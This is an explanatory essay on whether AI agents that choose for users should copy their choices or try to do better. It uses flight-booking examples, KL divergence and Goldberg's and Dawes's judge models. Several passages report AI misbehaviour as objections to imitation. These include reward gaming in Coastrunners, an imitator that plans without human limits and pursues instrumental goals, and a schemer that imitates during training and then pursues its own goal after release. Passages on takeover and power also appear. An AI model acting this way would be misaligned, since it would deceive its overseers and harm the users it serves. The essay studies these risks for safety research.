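# Should an AI agent that chooses for people copy their choices or improve on them?

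## What it means to match or to beat a user's choices

AI systems increasingly act for people as well as answer their questions. They compare and book flights, fill shopping baskets, bargain over prices and, in some cars, drive. A delegated agent is an AI system that makes choices for a person, called its user. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes one common form, the proxy consumer, which recommends purchases or makes them itself.

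Developers can train an agent that chooses for people towards either of two targets. Matching means reproducing the choices the user would make, including the mistakes, with the same frequencies. Outcome optimization means picking the option that scores best on some measure of the user's good, even if the user would not have picked it. The two targets would coincide if the user always chose well and the measure left nothing out. Because users make mistakes and measures are incomplete, agents trained towards different targets will often make different choices, such as booking different flights for the same user.

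In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent picks an itinerary with an extremely long layover, perhaps on a nonrefundable ticket. The traveller would have wanted to avoid the layover but never said so. Longer instructions would rule out such layovers, but Hadfield and Koh doubt that instructions can ever be complete. They compare the task to writing a contract that covers every contingency, which is generally infeasible. More information about the user doesn't guarantee a solution either. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested agents that read a user's profile and inbox before ranking options such as plane tickets, and found that an agent can depart from the user's interest even when its prompt tells it to serve that interest.

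### Choices as probabilities

People who face the same options several times often choose differently, so matching a user's choices means matching a choice distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which a person, or a group of people, picks each available option in a given situation. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had subjects choose between pairs of lotteries and asked some of the questions three times, far apart and without warning. About 90% of the subjects gave different answers to the same question. When the three repetitions came in a row and the instructions announced them, 71% still did.

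Some models of delegation leave out choice frequencies. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) treats an AI agent as a choice function, which returns exactly one option for each menu. The paper studies a different failure, in which the agent can misread the menu and return something that was never on it. In practice, AI agents have choice frequencies of their own. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) ran AI buying agents 1,000 times in each product category, shuffled the products' positions between runs, and reported the results as market shares, which amount to each agent's own choice distribution.

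A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. The human policy is the one people actually follow. Developers do not have direct access to it, but they can train a model on records of behaviour to predict what people would do. That model is a learned human policy, and it can be wrong in situations where there are few records.

Imitation learning trains a model to do what demonstrators did. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the model to predict which action a demonstrator took in a given situation. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, built an imitator this way for Mountain Car, a toy task in which a car has to get out of a valley between two hills. The experimenter played the game by hand 901 times, and a small neural network learned to predict the experimenter's moves from those records.

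A single traveller books few flights, so a booking agent's records will usually come from many people. If 1% of travellers always want a certain ticket and the other 99% never do, an agent that copied the group's frequencies for each individual would sometimes sell that ticket to people who have no use for it. In the example below, the frequencies belong to one user.

### Noise and bias

An agent that matches a user's choices also copies their errors, meaning the choices they would reject on reflection. These errors come in two kinds, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with teams of friends at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster tightly but away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. This systematic deviation is bias. Another team's shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye, which is noise. A traveller who habitually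 takes the first ticket on the page, without considering how much sleep they will lose, has a bias. One who chooses a bad connection when booking late at night and a good one when booking the next morning is noisy.

One person's answers to the same question can vary a lot. Kahneman and colleagues report that when software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 Americans answered 88 questions a second time a few weeks after the first, including whether they would buy each of 40 products at a stated price. Averaged over 17 tasks, their answers matched their earlier ones 81.72% of the time, with partial credit for near misses on numerical questions.

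Someone who sees only the backs of the targets at the shooting range, where no bull's-eye is visible, can tell which teams' shots scatter but cannot tell a biased team from an accurate one. Similarly, a log of past bookings shows how much the user's choices vary but does not show whether the user's favourite option is any good. A developer can therefore remove noise using the log alone, by having the agent always choose the user's most frequent option. To remove bias, the developer needs some standard from outside the log.

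Making a user's choices consistent can be a mistake, because people sometimes vary them on purpose. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, nearly all the subjects who changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row later acknowledged it, and 79% said they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify. At least once, 29% of subjects paid a small fee to let a coin decide. Subjects changed their answers almost only on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. An agent that always gave these people the same lottery would take away variety they had chosen.

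Random and systematic errors also have different effects when many people use agents. Hadfield and Koh point out that mistakes by AI shoppers leave market prices informative if the markets are large and the mistakes are independent and average to zero. If the agents are systematically biased towards certain marketplaces, prices could stop reflecting what people want.

### Four flights

Outcome optimization needs a standard from outside the log, and in practice that standard is a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for the user's good that developers train or tell the agent to raise. Carey's notation makes the relation explicit. The true value of an action $a$ is

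$$U^*(a) = U(a) + I(a),$$

where $U$ is the explicit reward that the agent sees and $I$ is an implicit reward that it does not. The implicit part may be positive, in which case the score undersells the action. When it is negative, it is a hidden cost: harm to the user that the proxy score leaves out. One of Carey's examples is an agent that learned the boat-racing game Coastrunners and raised its score by circling endlessly to hit a single boost, without finishing the race.

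This example uses invented numbers to show how an agent pursuing each target would treat a hidden cost. A user regularly flies the same route and has four tickets to choose from.

| Ticket | How often the user picks it | Proxy score | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 2 | 0 |
| C | 19% | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1% | 10 | 10 |

The score might mostly reflect price, and D is very cheap. D is also a self-transfer ticket, which joins flights from separate airlines. Each leg of such a trip can be a separate contract, as the European Consumer Centre's *Differences in flight tickets purchases* explains. If the first flight runs late and the passenger misses the second, the second airline doesn't have to provide another flight free of charge, and the passenger bears the loss. The hidden cost of 10 is the average harm per trip, on the same scale as the score.

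A matching agent books each ticket as often as the user would. Its expected score is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.19 \times 3 + 0.01 \times 10 = 1.77.$$

It buys D once in a hundred trips, so its expected hidden cost is $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$, and the user nets 1.67. An agent that maximizes the proxy score buys D every time. Its score is 10, but the hidden cost is also 10, so the user nets 0.

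Now suppose the hidden cost of D is 100, because a missed connection means a missed wedding. Neither agent can observe this cost, so neither changes its behaviour. The matching agent's hidden cost rises to 1 and its net falls to 0.77, while the maximizing agent's net falls to −90. Each extra point of hidden cost lowers the maximizing agent's net by a full point but the matching agent's by only a hundredth of a point, because the matching agent copies a user who rarely bought D.

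The maximizer does better than the matching agent until D's hidden cost passes about 8.3. With no hidden cost, it nets 10 against the matching agent's 1.77. When D's hidden cost is 10 or 100, an agent with a complete score would beat both by booking ticket C every time, since C is worth 3 and has no hidden cost. The matching agent books C on fewer than one trip in five.

People may confuse the matching agent with a third agent, one trained to maximize match rate. Ellis and Huang evaluate AI agents by their match rate, the share of a user's later choices that an agent predicts correctly. Matching the user's choice distribution does not give the highest match rate. An agent that draws tickets at the user's frequencies will agree with the user's own draw on a given trip with probability $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.19^2 + 0.01^2$, or about 38%, while an agent that always books A will agree half the time.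 Training for match rate would thus remove the noise but keep any bias behind the user's fondness for A, and here it would leave the user with a net of 1, worse than plain matching.

### How far an agent strays

Many possible agents lie between the matcher and the maximizer, and comparing them takes a measure of how far an agent's choices are from the user's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options it is

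$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

This measure is the average, over all options, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, with each option weighted by its probability under $P$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the result because only the first supplies the weights.

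Take the four flights again, and lump A, B and C together as ordinary tickets. The user buys an ordinary ticket 99% of the time and D 1% of the time. Suppose an agent buys D on half of all trips, and otherwise divides its bookings among A, B and C as the user does. With the agent first,

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61 \text{ nats}.$$

With the user first,

$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64 \text{ nats}.$$

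The contrast is greater for an agent that never buys D and otherwise follows the user's proportions. With the agent first, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.99)$, only about 0.01 nats. With the user first, it is infinite, because the user sometimes buys something to which the agent gives zero probability. *TMPO* (2026) derives the general result that dropping an option the user sometimes chooses makes the divergence infinite with the user first, but adds exactly zero to the sum with the agent first.

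The agent-first order penalizes an agent for doing what the user rarely does, while the user-first order penalizes it for failing to do what the user does. Technical papers call these two orders reverse and forward KL. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) calls a divergence forward when the fixed reference comes first and reverse when the distribution being trained comes first. Here the user's choices are the reference, so user-first is forward and agent-first is reverse.

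Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, minimizes the divergence in the user-first order, as *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) shows. Training therefore pushes a clone to cover everything in the records, including rare mistakes. The order matters when the model is too simple to copy the user exactly, since an exact copy would bring the divergence to zero in either order. If half of all drivers pass a parked van on the left and half on the right, a crude clone may spread its probability across both and steer somewhere in between. An agent trained on the agent-first order would tend to settle on one side. Training that sets a reward against a divergence from a reference policy commonly uses the agent-first order, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) sets out, so such an agent incurs a small penalty for dropping a human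 habit but a large one for acts that people almost never perform.

There are four main positions on how the agent should choose among the user's four tickets. It can match the user, booking each ticket as often as the user would. It can optimize, booking the ticket with the highest proxy score. It can act as a quantilizer, Jessica Taylor's proposal, which ranks the choices a person might make by score and picks at random from the top fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Finally, the agent can pursue a high score but incur a penalty that grows as its choices diverge from those of a reference policy, usually a learned human policy.

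## The case for choosing as the user would

Of the four positions, matching seems the hardest to defend, because a matching agent repeats mistakes that it could have avoided. Some defenders accept these mistakes for the sake of safety, since an agent that does only what people do will not do the strange and harmful things that a maximizer might. Others accept them because they think an agent that acts in someone's name ought to act as that person would. For safety, the agent can copy almost any ordinary person, since ordinary people rarely do anything catastrophic, but to represent a user it has to copy that particular user.

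### Nothing the user wouldn't do

In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the simplest matching agent, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Christiano ends up rejecting the copycat, but he grants it one large advantage, that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." This rules out most catastrophes without anyone having to list them. For example, a copycat won't try to take over the world unless its user would do so in the same situation.

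In the four-flight example, an exact copy buys ticket D only as often as the user does, so its average hidden cost equals the user's. When hidden costs have no upper limit, only pure imitation guarantees this. The developer doesn't need to know what the hidden costs are, or even that they exist.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply similar reasoning to very capable systems. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept human extinction. An AI system that seized control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to distinguish from a human. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, so an advanced imitator should be especially unlikely to behave this way. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people who predict otherwise need to explain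 carefully how the training would go wrong and show that each step is plausible.

An agent that books flights needs to do more than avoid causing human extinction. People also commit fraud and drive drunk, and a good imitator of people in general would do these things about as often as they do. The argument also applies only to good imitators. If a driving model skids in a way none of its demonstrators did, it has no example to copy and may well crash.

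Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planning agents that developers train to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict the planners and largely leave imitators alone. Today's leading systems fall somewhere between the two. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents, which learn by pursuing a reward, but which developers keep close to a model that only predicts. The case for pure imitators doesn't automatically extend to these systems.

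It may also be hard to keep an agent purely imitative. People go on learning at work, and a model that stops learning when its training ends will fall behind the person it copies. Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, considers having a program gather new data and retrain the model in a loop. If that worked, he points out, the learning would come from the loop and not from imitation. The agent's safety would then depend on what the loop trained it to do. If developers started with a copy of a polite negotiator and retrained it every week on the discounts it obtained, it might soon stop being polite.

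### Planning without human limits

People plan, so a model that imitates their decisions well will probably learn some form of planning. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), Krueger warns that training is unlikely to recover the human planning process exactly, and that a model with a slightly different process could pursue a different aim. For example, a human might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, or gain only a limited amount of satisfaction from any outcome, and the model might learn to plan without learning that limit.

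Suppose a user haggles over a used car for twenty minutes and then gives up. A model that had learned to haggle, but not to give up, might pester the seller for weeks. It might also acquire things that help with almost any plan, such as money or information about the seller. Krueger calls such intermediate aims instrumental goals, and they make a misdirected planner dangerous even when its final aim is as harmless as getting a cheaper car.

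Krueger says he is quite uncertain how much his objection matters. He notes that small mistakes in imitating people may be harmless, and that developers could deliberately choose models that are bad at planning.

Cohen and Hutter restate the objection this way. Learning algorithms tend to favour simple rules that fit the data, and "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "accomplish X as a human would". If an imitator adopted the simpler rule for some task, it might then act on it, and the optimal way to accomplish almost anything could involve first taking control of everyone's resources.

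They reply that the simpler rule doesn't fit the data. A predictor has to account for all its records, and in most of them people are plainly not acting optimally. The predictor would therefore need an awkward combination of rules that made it behave like a human in general but like a perfect planner in a few special contexts. Even there the fit would be poor, since no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense the objection requires. People who spend hours on the wording of a paper are being very thorough, but they are far from a planner that would take over the world to make sure the wording is right.

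Cohen and Krueger had already argued about this in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post in which Cohen asked whether large numbers of fast human imitations could prevent anyone from building a more dangerous AI. Cohen argued that a predictor that weighs hypotheses by how well they fit the evidence would quickly discard every hypothesis that the person it is predicting is a superhuman planner with a particular goal, because such a planner would have done things that the person did not do. Krueger called this a very good argument but was unsure how decisive it was. He suspected that neural networks learn in leaps, so a network might learn to plan in general before it learned the human restrictions on planning, and would be dangerous in the interval.

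That interval matters if someone uses a model before it is fully trained. It could also persist where there are few records, because a network trained on only two examples of a user haggling has had little chance to learn when the user gives up. Cohen's reply is therefore strongest for everyday choices and weaker for rare ones, such as buying a house.

A further worry is that good behaviour during training may prove little about behaviour afterwards. Cohen and Hutter take this one from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, and adapt it to imitation. In their version, a part of the network with its own goal imitates people during training so that the training will leave it unchanged, and then pursues its goal once the developers release the model. Cohen and Hutter make two replies:

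- The scheming part would need to believe that it lives on a computer in a lasting world, and that its outputs now affect what it can do later. Nothing about predicting human actions requires such beliefs, so there is little reason for training to produce them.
- Some other part of the network must be working out what a human would do. During training, the schemer's only useful job is to approve that part's answer, and a rock could do the same. Training should therefore wear the schemer away and put its capacity to better use.

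Both replies are predictions about which networks training will favour. They give good reasons to think scheming imitators are unlikely, and they fit the "probably" in the paper's title.

### Power or will

Cohen and Hutter mainly argue that an imitator of humans is unlikely to take control of humanity because no human ever has. In an Effective Altruism Forum comment on their paper, Matthew Barnett agrees that imitation is likely to be safe but thinks this inference is weak. He says no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to. History therefore offers no evidence about what people, or a faithful imitation of them, would do if they suddenly gained that ability. Barnett can easily imagine that some people would use it to subjugate everyone else.

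His own reason for expecting imitators to be safe is that they won't be extremely powerful. He considers this a poor basis for a safety strategy, since countless proposals could make AI safe by keeping it weak.

Another forum user answered that most people lose interest in power long before they could control the world. The user argued that someone who received $10 million would do well to put it in exchange-traded funds and would have little desire to take risks to turn it into $10 trillion. The user added that people tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator would do the same, and that there would be many imitators to hold one another back. Barnett replied that people gain power gradually because they can't gain it quickly. He said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion that they could obtain and spend without the consent of others.

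Barnett seems to be right about control, since most people who haven't conquered the world couldn't have. Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction holds up better because it depends on what people want. Barnett himself is "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people wouldn't want to cause human extinction, although he stresses that this extrapolates to circumstances nobody has experienced.

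The objection hardly matters for an agent that books flights, since millions of people have booked flights with the same powers. It matters more when an agent can do what no person could, such as bargain with ten thousand sellers at once. A user who has never cornered the market in concert tickets may only have lacked the means. Cohen's proposal to run many imitations at high speed raises the same difficulty, because each copy might act as a person would while the group had powers that no person has ever had.

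### Acting in someone's place

Nate and Kate are each planning a dinner out. Restaurant A is exciting but takes no reservations, and each has about an even chance of getting in. Restaurant B is mediocre but certain to have a table. Both value dinner at A more than twice as much as dinner at B. Nate tries his luck at A, and Kate books B. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, use this example to show that even if an agent knows everything about what its users value and how likely each outcome is, it may not know what they would choose unless it also knows their attitudes to risk.

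An agent that maximized expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, would send both diners to A, because half of something worth more than twice B is worth more than B. Such an agent would overrule many people. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite lottery experiments by Holt and Laury in which 56–81% of participants were averse to risk, 13–29% were neutral and only 6–15% sought it.

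In a report published by the research organization Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for an agent's attitude to risk. A Proxy Agent represents its user and copies their attitude, so Kate's agent would book B. An Off-the-Shelf Tool is meant to produce good outcomes, and its developers set its attitude to risk or confine it to a narrow range. Users exercise control by choosing among several tools with known track records, much as employees do with pension funds.

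Whether an agent should be a tool or a proxy depends partly on whether people's attitudes to risk matter in themselves. Suppose a cautious client discovers that a financial adviser staked all their retirement savings on an extremely risky bet, which paid off and left them with slightly more money than a safe investment would have. If caution is only a strategy for getting money, the client has lost nothing of value. If the client also cares about not having their savings put at such risk, the adviser has deprived them of something despite the profit. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the first view of caution favours a tool and the second favours a proxy.

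Whether an agent should defer to its user also depends on its job. Attorneys and personal assistants speak for their clients, and other people treat their actions as the client's own. Clatterbuck and colleagues do not count doctors and travel agents as representatives in this sense. By that classification, an agent that only books flights is closer to a tool, but one that answers email and arranges meetings in its user's name should defer to the user. Responsibility is also easier to assign when an agent chooses as its user would. A user can take some credit for a dinner that an assistant arranged well, but can justifiably disown an insulting email that they would never have written.

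Human representatives don't always meet this standard. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents for planning medical care, notes that current policy asks a proxy deciding for a patient who cannot speak to follow the patient's wishes, but that proxies often reinterpret or override those wishes under stress or conflict. An AI proxy might be more faithful because a distraught family wouldn't put it under stress. But few patients have faced the same end-of-life decision even once before, so the agent has no distribution of past choices to match. It would have to infer the patient's choice from their values, and it would be only as faithful as that inference is accurate.

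### When the user is reckless

Deferring to users can leave them with much less money. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab showing how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014 in several model portfolios. The conservative portfolio reached $389,519 and the aggressive one $892,028, though the aggressive portfolio's worst loss was 44.4%, against 14.0% for the conservative one. A saver who picks the safe option every time may therefore end up with far less in retirement, which is what a cautious saver fears. An agent that defers to such a person has to decide whether to invest this month's money as cautiously as they would or to act on their worry about having too little in old age.

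At the other extreme, some users take risks that endanger themselves or others. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider it unacceptable to build a car that copies drivers who like to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit and cut across lanes of traffic. One of their design options is therefore "deference with guardrails", under which an agent copies its user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is unreasonable. They give no general test of what is unreasonable, because that depends on the stakes and the setting. They also doubt that a developer could responsibly offer an investment assistant that put everything into lottery tickets, even to a customer who asked for one. A human financial adviser cannot stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but has no duty to help.

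A cautious user can also end up with a reckless agent. If a user dreads being late, their car might calculate that speeding gives them the best chance of arriving on time. As in Krueger's objection, this agent shares the user's goal but has dropped the user's limits on how to pursue it. An agent that copied the user's driving would keep to the speed limit if the user does. Copying what people do can therefore be safer than copying one attitude and optimizing for it.

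Developers also have to find out a user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people's choices in hypothetical experiments don't predict their actual choices, and that different ways of measuring the same person's attitude give inconsistent results. They suggest starting with broad classes of risk, like a broker's three portfolios, instead of a finely fitted model of each user. They also suggest that after a bad result, an agent should contact its user, explain that the result had, say, a 20% chance of happening, and ask whether the user still wants decisions of that kind.

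The representation argument supports copying an attitude that the user would stand by, such as Kate's preference for a certain table. It gives no obvious reason to copy her mistakes, such as booking the wrong evening. But a developer can't tell from a log of her bookings which choices express her character and which are errors. A developer who removes everything that looks irrational to an expected-value maximizer will also remove Kate's caution, while one who matches all her choices will keep both the caution and the errors.

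### What users give up for better results

The case for choosing as the user would be weaker if people cared mainly about results. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tested how far people will trade control for better outcomes. In each of three experiments, about 210 participants rated their preference between a human expert and an algorithm on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The experiments varied whether each decision-maker promised good or mediocre results, and whether it left the final say to the participant or acted automatically.

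The first experiment used an imagined investment that returned either 21% or 3%. The second repeated the choice with £1 of real money. In the third, participants imagined that the decision-maker would pick them a romantic date with either 95% or 75% accuracy. The table shows the average movement along the scale towards a decision-maker that offered more. Each cell lists the figure for the algorithm first, then the one for the human expert.

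| Decision | Effect of better results | Effect of leaving the final say to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 2.4 and 2.1 points | 0.5 and 0.7 points |
| Investing, real money | 2.0 and 1.9 points | no significant effect |
| Dating, imagined | 1.3 and 1.2 points | 1.7 and 1.7 points |

Investors wanted the better return and cared little about control. When the money was real, Schaap and colleagues detected no effect of control. Daters cared about both, but more about control. They also slightly preferred the human matchmaker overall, whereas investors had no overall preference for a human.

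The difference may be partly due to the sizes of the rewards. A return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%, while 95% accuracy is only about a quarter better than 75%, so the investors had more to gain by giving up control. The real stakes were also small, at £1 per person, and people might be less willing to give up control of their pensions.

The experiments measured the right to approve or refuse a decision, which is different from having an agent that decides as the user would. Users stay in control only if the agent asks before it buys, whether it optimizes outcomes or closely copies their choices. The results therefore can't show that people want to be copied. They suggest that many people would accept a tool for decisions where success is easy to measure, such as financial ones, but resist handing over decisions where a good result is harder to define. In those decisions, a proxy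 score is also more likely to leave something out.

### The robot that always fails

Both arguments for matching assume that the agent can copy the user. *Against mimicry* uses an example to show what may happen when it can't. A human is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the human does.

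The sensible thing for the robot to do is to stack the blocks slowly. But the human never does that, and so by several natural measures the best imitation is a robot that fails every time. Consider the KL divergence with the agent first. A robot that always fails does with probability 1 what the human does with probability 0.05, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{robot}\,\|\,\text{human}) = 1 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.05} = \ln 20 \approx 3.0 \text{ nats}.$$

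If the robot instead stacks the blocks slowly with any probability $s$ above zero, even one in a million, the sum contains the term $s \ln (s/0)$, which is infinite. The closest available copy of the human is therefore a robot that never succeeds, even though the human nearly always does.

Counting agreements gives the same answer. A robot that always fails matches the human on the 5% of trials where the human also fails. A robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% matches the human on only 0.25% of trials. Christiano adds that constant failure makes the robot hardest to tell from the human, although this depends on the test. For example, a judge who sees a single trial and guesses who performed it can be right 97.5% of the time against either robot.

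The problem would remain without the infinity. Suppose the human did stack slowly once in a thousand trials, and still failed in fifty. The closest copy in the agent-first order keeps the human's proportions among the things it can do, so it would fail about 98% of the time and succeed about 2%. A booking agent could get stuck in the same way. Suppose airlines' websites blocked automated customers from buying tickets A, B and C, so the agent could buy only D, the user's rarest mistake, or a sensible new ticket that the user had never bought. The closest copy would buy D on every trip.

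Cohen responded to the block-stacking case in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, pointing out that a good predictor of human actions minimizes the divergence in the other order, with the human first. Such an imitator could still fail if it had too few examples or learned badly, but it would come to do everything humans do that it is able to learn. In his view, people who complain that it should simply get the task done are wishing for a more capable kind of safe AI, which would be better if anyone knew how to make one.

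Cohen's answer works well when the agent can do everything the user can. A booking agent that can buy all four tickets has no reason to settle on the worst. But the answer fails for Christiano's robot, which can't stack as fast as the human. With the human first, the sum includes $0.95 \ln(0.95/0)$ for the fast stacking, so the divergence is infinite for every policy the robot could adopt and gives no basis for choosing between them.

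The result changes little if the robot is slightly more skilled and can stack fast on at most 1% of trials. The human-first divergence is about 4.18 nats if the robot fails on the other 99%, and about 4.33 nats if it stacks slowly on 94% and fails on 5%. Failing still gets the better, lower score because a success that the human never had doesn't reduce the divergence in either order.

A developer could change what counts as the same action. If the records showed only whether the blocks ended up stacked, a robot that stacked slowly 95% of the time would be a perfect copy, with a divergence of zero. But deciding that success matters and speed doesn't requires a view about what the user is trying to achieve, and matching was supposed to make such a view unnecessary. Christiano doubts there is an easy and principled way out. He thinks falling back on maximization is sensible and is the only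 response researchers really understand, though he would still like to repair direct imitation.

He suggests narrowing the gap between human and machine by having the user operate the robot by remote control, so that the user's actions take the same form as the robot's. If the task is too hard to perform that way, one AI can handle the basic motions while the human decides how to sequence them. A second AI then learns to imitate the human and the helper as a pair. A person working through the robot's slow arms would presumably stack the blocks slowly, and the records would then include slow successes to copy. The method could also let imitators exceed what people can do unaided.

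An agent trained this way is guaranteed only to do nothing that the user and the helper together wouldn't do. Cohen and Hutter's appeal to what no human has ever done therefore gets weaker as the helper becomes more capable. The agent also copies the helper's mistakes. If a booking assistant kept putting ticket D at the top of the page, and the user accepted it on half of all trips, a perfect copy of the pair would also buy D on half of all trips.

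## The case for choosing better than the user would

A traveller who flies home every Friday occasionally books a Saturday ticket by mistake. An agent that matched this traveller's choices would book Saturday just as often, which would benefit nobody and leave the traveller paying to change the ticket. Copying people can protect them from strange and harmful acts and respect their character, but a slip like this doesn't reflect it. Most people who hand over a task want it done well. The investors in Schaap and colleagues' experiments, for example, cared much more about a higher return than about having the final say.

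It is hard to say how a developer would find out which of a user's choices are mistakes, especially when that depends on what the user really wants.

### Always taking the favourite

Using only a log of past choices, an agent can remove random errors by always taking the user's most frequent choice. If a user picks the better of two tickets 60% of the time and otherwise errs at random, the agent will buy the better ticket every time. But this method makes a consistent bias worse. If the user picks the worse ticket 60% of the time because the booking site lists it first, the agent will buy the worse ticket on every trip.

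The agent also has to learn which ticket is the favourite. If the user picks the better ticket 60% of the time, that ticket has only a 68% chance of being ahead in the log after five trips. The chance rises to about 85% after 25 trips, but few people face the same two tickets that many times. Developers can learn more from the records by fitting one model to a user's choices across many different trips, or by pooling the records of many users.

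### Models that beat the people they copy

Psychologists fitted models to individual people long before AI agents existed. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) modelled 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on 11 personality-test scores per patient. Each patient's actual diagnosis was either psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to build the models, so each model could learn only how its psychologist tended to judge.

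When Goldberg compared the ratings and the models' predictions with the diagnoses, 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models' predictions. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their psychologists.

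Goldberg attributes the result to consistency. A clinician "has his days", as he puts it, and may rate the same test result differently when tired or bored. A weighted sum always gives the same answer. But it also loses any real insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores are alarming only in combination. Goldberg writes the model's advantage over the judge, measured in correlation with the truth, as

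$$\Delta = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}.$$

Here $R_e$ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and $R_s$ how well the judge's model predicts the judge. $G$ is the correlation between the two sums' predictions, and $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and of the judgments that the sums don't explain. The term before the minus sign is the gain from consistency, and the term after it is the loss from leaving out the judge's insight. For the average psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08. The gain was therefore about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05, so the models did slightly better than the psychologists.

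Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling them one at a time, with a correlation of 0.35. A model of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the model could remove little more, and it still lost some of the psychologists' insight.

A weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses instead of the psychologists' ratings reached 0.46, so anyone with only the ratings would have missed most of the possible improvement. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about the value of some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it.

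In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes questioned whether such models owe any of their success to the judges' expertise. He and a colleague, Corrigan, had built 10,000 models for each of five prediction tasks. They set the size of each weight at random but kept its direction, so that a higher test score, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every piece of information the same weight. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the truth.

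| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

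The models of the judges beat the judges in every task, but random weights did about as well as those models, and equal weights did better. The judges mainly contributed knowledge of which facts mattered and in which direction. Dawes repeats the summary he and Corrigan gave, that the trick is to know what to look at "and then know how to add".

If this carried over to flights, an agent would need to learn little more than that a user likes low prices and short layovers. But Dawes notes that the exact weight given to each feature matters when good features tend to exclude each other. Cheap tickets often have long layovers, so the weight a user puts on price can decide which ticket is best.

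Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of such models. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified 72% correctly. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after correcting for some very lopsided financial ratios, and found that 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. The outcome depended on how the modeller prepared the data. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, which compares results across studies, concludes that modelling a judge will improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, which is consistent with Goldberg's improvement of 0.03.

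### Outplaying one's teachers

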